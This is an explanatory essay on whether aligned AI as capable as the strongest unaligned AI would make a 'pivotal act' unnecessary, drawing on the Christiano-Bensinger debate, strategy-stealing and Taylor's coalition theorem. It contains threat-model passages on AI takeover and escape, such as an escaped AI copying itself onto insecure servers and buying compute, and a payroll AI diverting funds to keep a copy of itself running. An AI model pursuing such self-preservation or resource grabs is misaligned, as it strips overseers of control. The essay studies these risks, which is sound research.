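# Would aligned AI as capable as the strongest unaligned AI remove the need for a pivotal act?

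## The question and the terms it uses

*Competitive alignment* is the ability to build AI that does what people want and is about as capable and cheap as the best AI that does not. A *pivotal act* is an action, usually one that an advanced AI makes possible, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Some researchers aim for competitive alignment, hoping that people with trustworthy AI could look after themselves in a world that also contains untrustworthy AI. Others aim for a pivotal act because they think such a world would not last long and that somebody has to shut the dangerous projects down.

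The two goals came into conflict in a 2022 comment thread on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk. The thread was about a write-up of a conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pressed junior researchers to say what they wanted their AI system to do in the world before they explained how they would train it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented that he wanted AI to do a great many ordinary things, from running factories to enforcing the law, about as well as unaligned AI could. He thought researchers should keep that goal in mind day to day, rather than a story about one world-saving task. He saw the core issue as Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone could achieve competitive alignment at all.

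Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied that this was not the main disagreement. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Suppose, he wrote, that people could align AGI systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, say five years after the invention of AGI. On his model, they would still have to use the aligned system to carry out a pivotal act immediately, or die. He cared about whether every misaligned system would fail to find a way to kill all humans if everyone muddled along and did nothing radical. "Equal capability doesn't solve the problem when attackers are advantaged," he wrote. Christiano answered that better defences, laws and treaties were the normal response to destructive technology, and that a later, better-equipped society would face the harder versions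 of the problem.

So Christiano had located the dispute in whether competitive alignment is possible, and Bensinger in whether it would be enough.

### Aligned AI and what alignment costs

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. An AI that runs a firm's payroll and pays the wrong person by mistake is aligned but incompetent. It would be unaligned if it diverted money to rent computers to keep a copy of itself running, even if it did the bookkeeping well. Many researchers also want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction, oversight and shutdown by its human operators. A corrigible payroll system lets the staff switch it off halfway through a run, even if it expects the run to go better without them.

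The definition specifies whose wishes the AI follows, but not whether those wishes are decent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, gives an example in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, Carlsmith does not count it as having "gone rogue", because its designers intended that. So even if every AI were aligned, one could still try to kill everyone. Similarly, Christiano told Bensinger that if researchers solve competitive alignment, people who cause trouble on purpose will make up a larger share of the problem than misaligned AI.

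Alignment is competitive when an aligned system is as useful per dollar as an unaligned one. Suppose two companies sell AI that designs drugs, and only one of the systems is aligned. The aligned system is competitive if a hospital gets as many useful drugs per dollar from it as from the other. The *alignment tax* is whatever capability, speed or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. If a company spends six extra months on safety training and then ships a model that writes code 10% more slowly than its rival's, the tax includes both the delay and the slower coding. Under perfect competitive alignment, the tax is zero.

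*Parity* is the state in which the best aligned systems equal the best unaligned systems in capability. It does not measure how much each side owns. If the aligned side can run a thousand copies of its system and the unaligned side a million, the two sides are at parity in capability but far from equal in power. Christiano hopes that people with aligned AI can hold their own against a coalition that uses unaligned AI liberally, but he assumes that this coalition is the smaller side.

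Much writing on alignment is about achieving less than parity. Carlsmith says people have solved the alignment problem if they have built superintelligent agents (AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task), can safely draw out the main useful abilities of those agents, and have access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They must also have avoided a "loss of control", by which he means rogue AIs becoming the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. A developer could meet all these conditions and still be slower than a reckless rival.

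Carlsmith uses "fully competitive safety" for a much harder standard, under which a developer must be able to keep scaling safely up to the most powerful AI that technology will ever permit, while keeping pace with competitors who take hardly any precautions. This requires an extremely low alignment tax at every level of capability. He places "adequately competitive safety" between the two standards. It requires only that the tax be low enough to avoid loss of control, given the competitors who actually exist. Carlsmith thinks this is enough, and it is, though partly by definition, since a world qualifies only if the catastrophe does not happen. The term therefore cannot help to decide whether equal capability would prevent the catastrophe. Fully competitive safety is useful for that question because it describes the aligned side's position in the race and leaves the outcome open. It is also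 the closest match in his scheme to what Bensinger granted for the sake of argument, although Bensinger needed equality only at one date.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a solution in his sense may come too late. A rogue AI may already be loose by then, the careful developer may hold too small a share of the world's power, or its methods may not keep up in a race that is still running. Aligned AI as capable as the strongest unaligned AI would solve the problem of keeping up, but Bensinger claims that the world could still be lost.

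### Pivotal acts and the danger they would end

Arbital, a wiki that holds many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, formally defines the term "pivotal act". The LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* reports that the entry covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry also marks the term as guarded, meaning that people will want to stretch it and should not. The fear was that when an event turned out to matter less than its advocates had thought, they would be tempted to loosen the definition so that they could still call the event a pivotal act.

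In practice, researchers mostly use "pivotal act" for an act that removes the time pressure from competing AI projects. Curing a disease would not count. An attack on every semiconductor factory on Earth is a disputed case. One reason to deny that it would be pivotal is that the world ten years later would be different but not obviously better. But someone who expects AI to kill everybody within two years may well think that ten more years of alignment research would be decisive.

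Yudkowsky described the situation that he thinks calls for a pivotal act in a written debate with Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, in September 2021. In his best case, only a very few actors have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years, and they can agree among themselves not to scale their systems up to the point where they destroy the world. After that, too many others have the code and could destroy the world just by turning up its intelligence. He concludes that one of the early actors has to use its AGI before then to do something that prevents this, or in his phrase to "flip the gameboard".

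His usual example is to have the AGI build self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that most advanced AI runs on. He told Ngo that he does not plan on this, because releasing machines into the open world would require a great deal of alignment work and he had an easier act in mind, which he did not name. He uses the example to show how powerful the act would have to be, and how far it would be from anything that politicians now discuss.

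The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could build or release an AI that kills or disempowers everyone. It would begin when the first laboratory could train such a system and end when nobody could build or release one any longer, perhaps because states controlled the supply of advanced chips and inspected one another's data centres, or because defences had improved so much that a hostile AI would fail. A pivotal act is one proposed way to end the period, and part of the dispute is whether the alternatives would come in time. Carlsmith lists help with ending the period among the main benefits of a safe superintelligence, but adds that some of the methods, those that rely on heavy top-down control, are frightening in themselves.

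Bensinger's remark about attackers being advantaged is a claim about the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. If the attacker spends *A* and stopping the attack costs *k* times as much, the defender survives if its own spending *D* is at least *kA*. When *k* is 10, for example, a defender needs ten million dollars to stop an attacker who spends one million. A coalition that holds 99 percent of the world's resources and spends them all on defence can stop an enemy with the other 1 percent as long as *k* is no more than 99. If no amount of spending would stop the attack, *k* is infinite and no majority is large enough.

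Real conflicts have a different *k* for each kind of attack, and timing matters as well as money. The sketch is still enough to show that, although parity gives both sides equally good AI for turning money into plans, code and machines, it does not determine either side's budget or give any reason to expect that *k* equals 1.

A *hard takeoff* is a jump in which one AI system quickly becomes far more powerful than everything else. For example, a system might redesign itself over a few weeks, using each improvement to find the next, until it is more powerful than every laboratory and government combined. A commenter in the 2022 thread added that the system could also seize computing power, or its owners could run it on more machines. How far such a jump could go depends partly on the *free energy* in the world, meaning unused opportunities for gaining power, such as insecure computers. A new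 AI could exploit these opportunities unless others had used or closed them first.

The same commenter asked whether Christiano meant systems that stay competitive even through the huge gain in capability that a hard takeoff would bring. The question was fair, because parity on a given date matters little if one system then takes off and the other cannot follow without losing its alignment.

### Reaching parity, and being safe once there

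Whether developers can reach parity is mostly a question about AI research, specifically how hard alignment is and how much it reduces capability, while whether parity would be enough depends on conflict, politics and the physics of weapons. People easily confuse the two questions because some of the best-known pessimists are pessimistic about both. Yudkowsky opened his debate with Ngo by calling alignment extremely difficult, and in his argument for a pivotal act, developers look for the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that would still save the world. Anyone who heard only that could conclude, as Christiano did, that the rest of his argument was based on doubt about competitive alignment.

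This difference affects which evidence would resolve the disagreement. Showing that alignment doesn't make an AI less capable would resolve it as Christiano described it, but not Bensinger's version. Bensinger would have to concede if someone showed that defenders can reliably stop an opponent with equally good AI, though that wouldn't explain how to align an AI.

A later forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers whether alignment is enough by itself. It supposes that the first AGIs will probably follow the orders of the people who control them. It predicts disaster as AGI capable of improving itself spreads to more groups, because vicious people could order their AGI to attack first while better people hope for peace. A later edit adds that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even at some risk. In this scenario,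 the danger comes from people who control obedient AGI, so progress on alignment alone would not remove it.

Suppose, then, for the sake of argument, that developers do reach parity. This is a large concession, as nobody has yet shown how to align a superintelligent system at any price. Three positions remain on what would follow:

- Christiano holds that parity would remove most of the danger from unaligned AI, because people with aligned AI could defend themselves and govern new technology much as societies do now, only faster.
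- Bensinger and Yudkowsky hold that parity fails wherever attackers have a large enough advantage, so that someone would still have to act decisively to stop dangerous AI being built.
- On a third view, which Andrew Critch holds and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* sets out, humanity does need a large change of course, but should not try to get the whole of it from a single act by one person, institution or AI system.

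Christiano and Bensinger could accept all the definitions above and still disagree, because they would answer at least one of four further questions differently.

1. Would parity last? The two sides might be equal when AGI is five years old and unequal a month later, through a hard takeoff or because the alignment tax rises as systems grow more capable.
2. Could the aligned side use its capability as freely as the unaligned side? The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, an equally resourced group of humans with aligned AI can do as well. The assumption fails if, for example, the humans must keep a population fed and safe while their opponent has nobody to protect.
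3. Who wins in software when attacker and defender have equally good AI? Both would search the same programs for the same flaws, one to exploit them and the other to repair them. Researchers can already measure some of this, which they cannot do for most of the dispute.
4. Does any route to killing everyone exist that nobody can block? An engineered disease is the usual candidate. In the arithmetic above, a single such route has an infinite *k*, and success against every other kind of attack would not make up for it.

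These questions bear most directly on the disagreement between Christiano and Bensinger. Critch's view also depends on how much a laboratory or state harms itself, and everyone's willingness to cooperate, by preparing to carry out a pivotal act alone.

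## The case that equal capability is enough

On AXRP, Christiano said he expected AI systems to do all the things that humans currently do for each other, and in the 2022 thread he described the good outcome as "like humans but faster".

### The work he wants aligned AI to do

Christiano wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI does, so that it can defend against a smaller coalition with unaligned AI. Being the larger side helps a good deal. Suppose aligned AI runs a country's thousand drone factories, and unaligned AI runs a hostile group's hundred factories 20 percent more efficiently. The group produces as much as 120 of the country's factories, so the country still produces more than eight times as much. The group would have to be ten times as efficient to match the country. "About as well" therefore leaves room for a small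 alignment tax.

He also wants AI to work on the dangers of AI itself, by making further progress on alignment and by helping to design, negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories that reduce the risk of anyone deploying unaligned AI. He wants AI to do this work as well as the machine-learning technology of the day allows, and doesn't use the rival's performance as the standard.

The rest of his list is government in a broad sense: making policy, enforcing the law, forecasting and responding to technological risks, making grants and running projects. He expects new risks to emerge rapidly as the world moves faster, so the institutions that deal with them have to speed up too.

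Another participant in the thread doubted that any of this would help, because better hardware, coding assistance and money might just lead to a misaligned system sooner. Christiano replied that future AI could automate his own job, alignment research, as well as the jobs of the people who make AI more capable. He did not think that AI had to be more useful for alignment than for dangerous work. He said it would be a valid aim for AI to speed up good developments at the same rate as it speeds up dangerous technology.

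Matching the strongest unaligned AI is a much weaker requirement than a pivotal act, but it is enough only if the balance between attack and defence is already tolerable and AI can speed up every step of the defence as well as the attack. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to develop and a society needs one year to prepare for it. If AI makes both processes ten times faster, the weapon takes about ten weeks and the preparation about five, so the society is still ready in time. But if the preparation includes a six-month medical trial that nobody can shorten, the weapon arrives first.

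Christiano thinks that asking what one task an AI system is for, as Yudkowsky often does, is the wrong way to examine a proposal like this. He compared it to questioning someone in 1800 who had a crystal ball that showed the year 2000. True answers would be about as complicated as an honest account of what people do today, and a listener who wanted one simple story would conclude that the person had no concrete picture. Christiano agreed that people should distrust abstract plans that nobody can make concrete. He also admitted that his own advice, to keep competitive alignment in mind as the daily goal, was a substantial claim about method, and he said the same of Yudkowsky's advice.

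Someone else in the thread defended Christiano's side with an analogy to passwords. A cryptographer who invents a better way for users to prove their identity does not need to explain what each user will do after logging in. Someone replied that a password system isn't meant to do good, whereas doing good is the purpose of alignment. On Christiano's definition, though, alignment is more like a password system than this, because whether the results are good depends on the users. He is relying on the fact that most people do not want to die and will use capable tools to stay alive.

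### Why no single act has to be pivotal

Christiano accepts more of Yudkowsky's picture of the future than his optimism about equal capability might suggest. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, he agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He thinks this could happen in an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He also thinks it will probably take years rather than decades, and might take months, to go from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisable world. If somebody had incredibly powerful unaligned systems running on a server farm, he thinks humans would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control.

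He claims that society will have changed before a vastly superhuman enemy arrives, not that present-day society could withstand one. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he argues, earlier systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research and development.

He expects these earlier systems for two main reasons. First, developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and training strongly selects against a system that could do them but holds back. A system that can develop nanotechnology will therefore have predecessors that visibly did something slightly less impressive. Second, he expects AI to improve itself mostly by doing research the way humans do, and to get better at this gradually, as it does at other work. He sees no threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself" and then far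 more capable than everything else.

In a world like that, Christiano argues, aligned AI can shorten the period of danger in several ways at once. It can advance alignment research, which lowers the alignment tax and gives developers less reason to deploy something unsafe. It can demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, which makes governments and laboratories more willing to act. It can also consume the free energy that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. He says the total reduction in risk can be large without any particular act being pivotal. For example, ten measures that each removed a fifth of the remaining risk would together leave only about 11 percent of the original risk.

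Christiano explained in a comment that the part about free energy refers to ordinary activities. Aligned AI would take the jobs that unaligned AI could have done, so that a newly escaped system could not easily earn money. It would improve the technology of armies and police until a misaligned AI had no significant advantage over them. It would also make computers very hard to hack, preferably by fixing their flaws. In the worst case, he would accept an aligned AI quickly breaking into any vulnerable machine so that a hostile system could not take it.

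Suppose an unaligned AI escapes from a laboratory with enough stolen money to run for a week. Today it might copy itself to thousands of badly protected servers, earn money from online work and buy more computing power, with each step giving it the means for a larger one. In Christiano's world, the same AI would have far less to work with. Other systems about as capable have already repaired or occupied the servers, competition has driven the pay for online work down to the cost of running a machine, and banks use AI to watch for accounts opened by escaped systems.

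One person who replied to the comment welcomed the aim but had three worries. First, an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link rather than a random one, so defenders must do a lot of work for each real gain in protection. Second, states defend against what other states want to do. They spy on each other, so their computers become more secure, but none of them wants to release a plague that kills everybody, so they may never build defences against one. Third, a sophisticated economy may be easier to disrupt than a simple one, because firms have arranged their supply chains for good returns in peacetime.

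The weakest-link objection is the most serious. The calculation about ten measures holds if each one reduces the danger from every direction. If each measure blocks only one of ten routes and the attacker can see which is still open, blocking nine may achieve almost nothing. Christiano's argument is strongest against an AI that must grow before it can do harm, since growth needs money, machines and time, and a crowded economy makes all of them scarce. It is weaker against an AI that needs few resources and only one unguarded route.

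Christiano objects to the way his opponents describe that second danger. When Bensinger asked whether all the misaligned systems would "just happen" to find no way of killing everyone, he answered that one could write the same sentence about terrorists, who have also failed so far, and not by accident. He expects vulnerability to terrorism to increase gradually as technology advances, and societies to respond as it does. A sceptic in the thread asked why anyone should expect the response to be adequate. That is especially fair to ask Christiano, who says in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge of this size, and that COVID lowered his confidence.

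### Ninety-nine shares out of a hundred

Much of this case depends on judgements about how technology and institutions will change. One mathematical argument does not depend on those judgements, but it has strong premises of its own. It comes from a theorem that the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

In Taylor's game, each of *n* players chooses one action from the same menu, without seeing what the others choose. The chosen actions and *x*, a fact about the environment that no player controls, determine each player's share of a prize. No share can be negative, and the game is "unit-sum" because the shares always add up to one. It is *symmetric* if swapping any two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else.

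A coalition is a set of players, and its policy is a probability distribution over the actions its members take. Suppose a coalition contains at least (*m* − 1)/*m* of the players, where *m* is a whole number greater than one, and knows the policies of everyone outside it. Taylor proved that the coalition then has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (*m* − 1)/*m*, whatever *x* turns out to be.

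Let *m* be 100, with 100 equal players and a prize of 100 shares. One player is an unaligned AI, and the other 99 are groups of people with aligned AI.

1. The unaligned AI chooses its action at random according to some policy *P*. It might, for instance, build mines with a probability of 70 percent and build factories with a probability of 30 percent.
2. Each of the 99 groups makes its own independent random choice according to the same policy *P*.
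3. All 100 players now behave in the same way. Since the rules are symmetric, nothing distinguishes the AI from any other player, and all of them must have the same expected number of shares. Call this number *e*.
4. The shares add up to 100, so 100*e* = 100, and *e* = 1.
5. The unaligned AI therefore expects one share, and the coalition expects the other 99.

The proof never uses the value of *x*, because Taylor wanted to know how a coalition could do well without good beliefs about its environment. Suppose *x* is the location of the only large oil field, and the unaligned AI has a better idea of where it is than the coalition does. The AI's policy will favour drilling there, and a coalition that copies the policy benefits from the better guess without understanding the geology.

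The same reasoning applies when the unaligned side has several members. If it has ten players out of a thousand, the other 990 divide into 99 blocs of ten, and each bloc copies the joint policy of the unaligned ten. Members of a bloc may have to coordinate as closely as the unaligned players do, but the blocs do not have to coordinate with one another. Taylor considers this important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it hard for a large coalition to keep a shared plan secret. For Christiano's argument, it means that the 99 blocs do not have to form a government or even agree on a goal.

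The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can make only one full copy of the opposing 40 percent, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that this bound can't be improved, because in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half. At 75, 90 or 99 percent, the coalition divides exactly into copies of the opposing side, and its guaranteed share of the prize equals its share of the players. Taylor calls the result good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems are aligned. It offers no reassurance for an aligned side that is equally capable but in the minority.

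### The strategy-stealing assumption

Applying the theorem to the future requires assuming that people can copy what an unaligned AI does. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gave this assumption its name. In Christiano's full statement, humans who match the AI's strategy gain a similar amount of *flexible influence* over the long-run future.

Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for. Money, land, computing power and political office are flexible, but a machine that can only turn iron into paperclips is not. Christiano specifies flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An unaligned AI may know what it wants from the start and plan directly for it. If it wants paperclips, humans cannot simply copy its plan, because they would end up with a universe full of paperclips.

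A commenter raised this difficulty, and Christiano answered that it was exactly what his assumption was about. He assumes that people can turn a good plan for achieving a particular long-term result into a plan for gaining influence in general. Often this looks easy. If the AI plans to buy mines, build factories and make paperclips, humans can buy mines, build factories and decide later what to make. It is harder when the AI gains its advantage by committing itself irrevocably to one result, because humans can't make the same commitment and still postpone the decision.

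In Taylor's game the coalition knows its opponent's policy, which a real coalition would seldom know. But if its own AI is as good at finding plans as its opponent's, the coalition may not need to know that policy. It can ask its AI for the best way to gain influence from its own position and expect a plan about as good as the one its opponent has found. With weaker AI, the humans would face plans they could neither invent nor recognise. Having an AI that plans from the coalition's own position also partly answers a problem Taylor raised about her own result. Real players are in different positions, so what works for one may be useless to another. She suggested treating each action in the game as a way of turning a player's circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources, but she did not think it was obvious how to copy such an action.

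Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked whether "assumption" was the right word. He read the post as recommending that researchers try to *make* it true that humans can match any strategy. He thought this goal would be wise only if it were not too hard to achieve and if matching the AI's strategies would secure most of what people want. Otherwise, he thought it would make more sense to seek an advantage big enough to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI, or to try to get governments to prevent it together. Christiano replied that he had meant something one could assume for the purpose of an argument, and that he would be glad of a better name for the research goal. Dai's alternatives are close to the pivotal act and its political substitutes, so the choice between them and matching the AI's strategies depends heavily on how nearly the assumption holds.

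The theorem's premises are stricter than they look, because they fix the size of the prize and allow no player to destroy any of it. If the unaligned AI could burn the whole prize and did so, all 100 players would still have equal shares, but they would receive nothing. Copying the AI's strategy would not help the coalition, because symmetry guarantees it only 99 percent of whatever remains, however little that is. An AI might also gain by threatening to burn the prize if it minded the loss less than its opponents did.

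Players in the game also cannot eliminate a rival. They all act at once, in a single round, so none can disable the other 99 before they choose. An engineered plague that kills humans and leaves computers running breaks that premise, and it also makes the game asymmetric, because it harms one kind of player and spares the other.

Taylor's theorem also guarantees only an expected share. Suppose one of the 100 players, chosen at random, wins the entire prize. This game satisfies all of Taylor's conditions, and the coalition's expected share is 99. Yet the unaligned AI has a 1 percent chance of taking everything, and if that includes the Earth, humanity goes extinct. The theorem does not distinguish between this lottery and a peaceful division in which the AI keeps one share and leaves the rest alone. The difference should matter a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether everyone will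 die, though it may matter little to somebody who cares mainly about how humanity uses the galaxies.

In a later exchange with Dai, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended the assumption of a fixed prize. He argued that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be mostly unit-sum for those who care chiefly about the long run, because they care about long-run resources and few things could change the total. His example of something that could was vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy the universe in its present form. He added that people might in principle have to defend themselves in aggressive or undesirable ways, such as living in a bunker sealed against disease. His defence is reasonable as a claim about long-run resources, but it also shows that a coalition could keep 99 percent of its long-run influence through a period that most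 of its members would regard as a catastrophe, or would not survive.

Christiano does not believe the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true. Much of his post is a list of eleven ways it could fail, including the alignment tax and the human need for a habitable planet. He still considers it a good approximation to start from and then correct. One later reader admired the list but concluded that the assumption was more or less totally false and not worth further thought. They disagree about how much the failures matter in total, and the theorem can't be used to settle that.

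He has another reason to think the approximation may be too cautious. A majority can stop the minority instead of settling for a proportional share. If people with aligned AI hold 99 percent of the world's resources, they can find the unaligned systems and shut them down instead of competing with them for centuries.

A result in Taylor's post shows how large this advantage can be. Each of 100 players chooses one of a thousand code words, and the players who chose the most popular word split the prize equally. A coalition of 51 players can pick a word at random and all use it. Each outsider then has a one in a thousand chance of guessing that word. The outsiders together expect less than a thousandth of the prize, and the coalition, though only a bare majority, expects the rest.

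However, this advantage depends on coordination. Unlike copying, which works even if the 99 groups never speak to each other, the code-word trick needs a shared secret. To shut down the minority, the majority would have to cooperate, know where the dangerous systems are and act before those systems do. A coalition that managed this would have ended the acute risk period by force, much as a pivotal act would. The difference is that most of the world would be acting openly, with AI that need not be far ahead of anyone else's.

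### Why a pivotal act needs competitive AI too

One apparent advantage of planning for a pivotal act is that, even if competitive alignment proves impossible, a laboratory might still align a limited system well enough to do one specific task. A participant in the 2022 thread made this point and added that researchers might have more influence over worlds where competitiveness can't be achieved. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning when he looks for the least dangerous task that would save the world.

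The thread also contains the reply that if people deploy powerful AI in a world already shaped by slightly less powerful AI, the weaker systems will have used up the easy opportunities to gain an advantage. Any pivotal act would then need a competitive system to carry it out.

In a world without other advanced AI, the first system that can design machines to melt every GPU faces human engineers who have never seen anything similar. If progress is gradual, other laboratories will have been running slightly weaker systems for months. Those systems may already have designed cruder machines of the same kind, along with ways to detect and destroy them. Companies and states will also use their AI to protect their GPUs. A careful laboratory whose safety measures have put it six months behind would have to defeat defenders whose AI is better than its own.

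The power that a pivotal act requires therefore rises with the power of everyone who might resist. Under gradual progress, a laboratory that gives up on competitive alignment also gives up most of its chance to act decisively, and it would need to be well ahead of parity to overpower the rest of the world. Christiano concluded in the thread that, even on Yudkowsky's pessimistic view, it would be better to complain about the difficulty of competitiveness than to speculate about what a pivotal act requires.

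The rejoinder fails if takeoff is hard. A system that surpasses all others within a few weeks finds most of the free energy still available and can use it whether or not it is aligned. Even if progress is gradual, a shortage of free energy does not hinder every actor equally. Stopping all dangerous AI projects while keeping people alive is a larger task than killing them, so a shortage could rule out the pivotal act before it rules out the attack. Bensinger could accept that the rejoinder explains why pivotal acts are difficult and still deny that equal capability makes them unnecessary.

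### Later versions of the argument

Christiano's fullest public statements of his case remain those from 2019 and 2022. Some later opposition concerned whether developers would ever build aligned AI as capable as the strongest unaligned AI. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, told him in December 2022 that he was pessimistic because AGI developers were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard in ways that people deal with badly, and there was little time to improve. None of these reasons shows that equal capability would be insufficient if developers achieved it.

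Other writers have since questioned whether parity is enough for safety. A summary of a talk by Carlsmith, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, describes "alignment + competition = okay" as a dominant orthodoxy among people who think about the far future. It reports that he urges them to explore alternatives and to study partial differences in values as well as the extreme cases. The formula is a fair shorthand for the strategy-stealing argument. Its weak point is competition, because Taylor's theorem protects a coalition's share only if its members are willing to do whatever their most ruthless competitor does.

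*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future dominated by a single AI with one in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a relatively stable balance. It says that planning for a single dominant AI is largely the stated strategy of leading Western laboratories and is very risky, though whether the plan is sensible depends on the alternatives. The stable balance is close to what Christiano hopes for. But the essay also considers a version in which AIs copy themselves until they reach the limits of the available energy, then face strong evolutionary selection. In that world, many AIs could remain equally capable for a very long time, and humans could still lose their share to whichever systems used the fewest resources to keep others alive.

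## The case that equal capability is not enough

Bensinger's reply to Christiano in the 2022 thread was only a few sentences long. Its central claim was that equal capability does not solve the problem "when attackers are advantaged". He did not say which attack he had in mind or how large the advantage would have to be. Written out as premises, the argument seems to be this:

1. After the invention of AGI, more and more actors will be able to build an AI that would kill everyone if it could. Sooner or later one of them will build it, on purpose or by accident.
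2. At least one way of killing everyone favours the attacker so heavily that defenders with equally good AI cannot stop it once it has begun.
3. Ordinary improvements in defences, laws and treaties will not close every such route before somebody uses one.
4. Everyone will therefore die unless somebody prevents all the other actors from building or releasing such an AI.
5. Preventing this throughout the world takes a very powerful AI, and only an aligned one would do the job as asked.

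Parity matters only in the last step. It gives people a system strong enough to carry out the pivotal act, which a much weaker aligned AI could not do. Bensinger can therefore value competitive alignment highly and still deny that it makes anyone safe by itself. On his view, it gives people a chance to carry out the act, but they would have to do so quickly because the other actors are catching up.

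Christiano rejects the third premise as a claim about the near future, but he accepts something like it in the long run. He told Bensinger that laws and treaties against particular technologies would probably be a stopgap. Where narrow agreements are impossible, he expects stronger general ones, and he thinks a strong world government may well eventually form. He denies that this has to happen soon or through a single act. He also complained that people at MIRI seem to think a world government is more likely to come from an AI laboratory taking over the world than from gradual political change or conflict among states. He found this view surprising and said nobody had argued for it. Another participant replied that he found Christiano's own expectations just as surprising, and that Christiano had not acknowledged this either.

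### More actors, each needing less power

Yudkowsky supports the first premise in more detail in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Later actors would need a smaller share of the world's computing power, so the ability would spread to more and weaker actors.

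This is why Yudkowsky thinks restraint by the strongest actors only delays the disaster. Suppose three companies have enough computing power to build a dangerous AI, and better algorithms halve the amount required each year. If the three companies agree to stop, three years later a company with an eighth of the original amount can build the same system. The agreement would have to cover that company too, and after another three years, one with a sixty-fourth. Yudkowsky says restraint would remove the deadline only if both hardware and software progress stopped completely everywhere on Earth.

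Yudkowsky also doesn't think anyone can escape the problem by building an AI too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is perfectly safe, he says, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He therefore wants an act large enough to stop every rival, and he thinks destroying all GPUs would take slightly more power than necessary.

He also denies that any *weak* pivotal act exists, meaning one that a safely limited AI could perform. The other actors do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people could solve the problem themselves, they would not be waiting for AI. So they need a system that can do things they could not have worked out, and such a system is powerful enough to be dangerous. He says that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public reasoning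 might be pleasant but would not stop a reckless laboratory.

Much of this concerns the difficulty of alignment, which Bensinger set aside when he supposed parity. If people can align AI as powerful as any in the world, they do not need a weak act. The prediction that dangerous actors multiply is still relevant, but Yudkowsky treats the ability to destroy the world as a fixed level that one actor after another reaches. If progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, the capability an attacker needs keeps rising because everybody else's AI improves too. The sixth actor to reach the old level is then a mortal danger only if the attacker's advantage is large enough to make up for arriving late, which is the second premise again.

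### When an attacker has the advantage

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, tries to work out exactly when a pre-emptive act is necessary. He starts from Yudkowsky's usual picture of a hostile AI that kills everyone with tiny self-replicating machines. The example supports a pivotal act, he argues, because this kind of war would have three properties:

- It is *offense-dominant*, meaning that attacking is easier than defending.
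- It is *intelligence-advantage dominant*, meaning that a small lead in intelligence makes up for a large shortage of material resources.
- It has low start-up costs, so an attacker can prepare for it cheaply or quietly.

Tyre thinks the case for a pivotal act requires some form of conflict that favours either the attacker or the smarter side, and that can be prepared with few resources or without being noticed. If no such conflict exists, he thinks many fairly well aligned AIs could defend the world even against the most powerful system in it, provided that this system is not too far ahead of the next best and that the AIs do not collude with one another.

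Offense dominance matters because a defender who can block an attack does not need to prevent it in advance. If machines that destroy the deadly ones were just as easy to build, people could rely on them. But showing that this particular weapon favours the defender would not help much, since a hostile AI would then choose another.

To explain the advantage of intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, fighting with fleets of drones. Tyre asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make up for its worse tactics. If it needs only a few, the side with more factories usually wins. If it needs thousands, a slightly smarter opponent is deadly even when it starts with almost nothing.

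This property cannot help the unaligned side under exact parity, because neither side is smarter. Bensinger supposed systems "exactly as powerful" as each other, so his argument must depend on the attacker having an advantage. The value of a small lead in intelligence still determines how closely the two sides must match. Christiano wants aligned AI to do things "about as well" as unaligned AI. That would be enough if 5 percent more machines could offset a 5 percent lead, but nowhere near enough if offsetting it took a thousand times as many.

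Someone in another forum discussion of pivotal acts cited an experiment suggesting that the chance of winning rises only gradually with computing power. Researchers trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and found that, over much of the range, a program needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games in three. They noticed that a simple lottery gives the same result if each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. In that lottery, a coalition with 99 times its enemy's computing power wins 99 times in 100.

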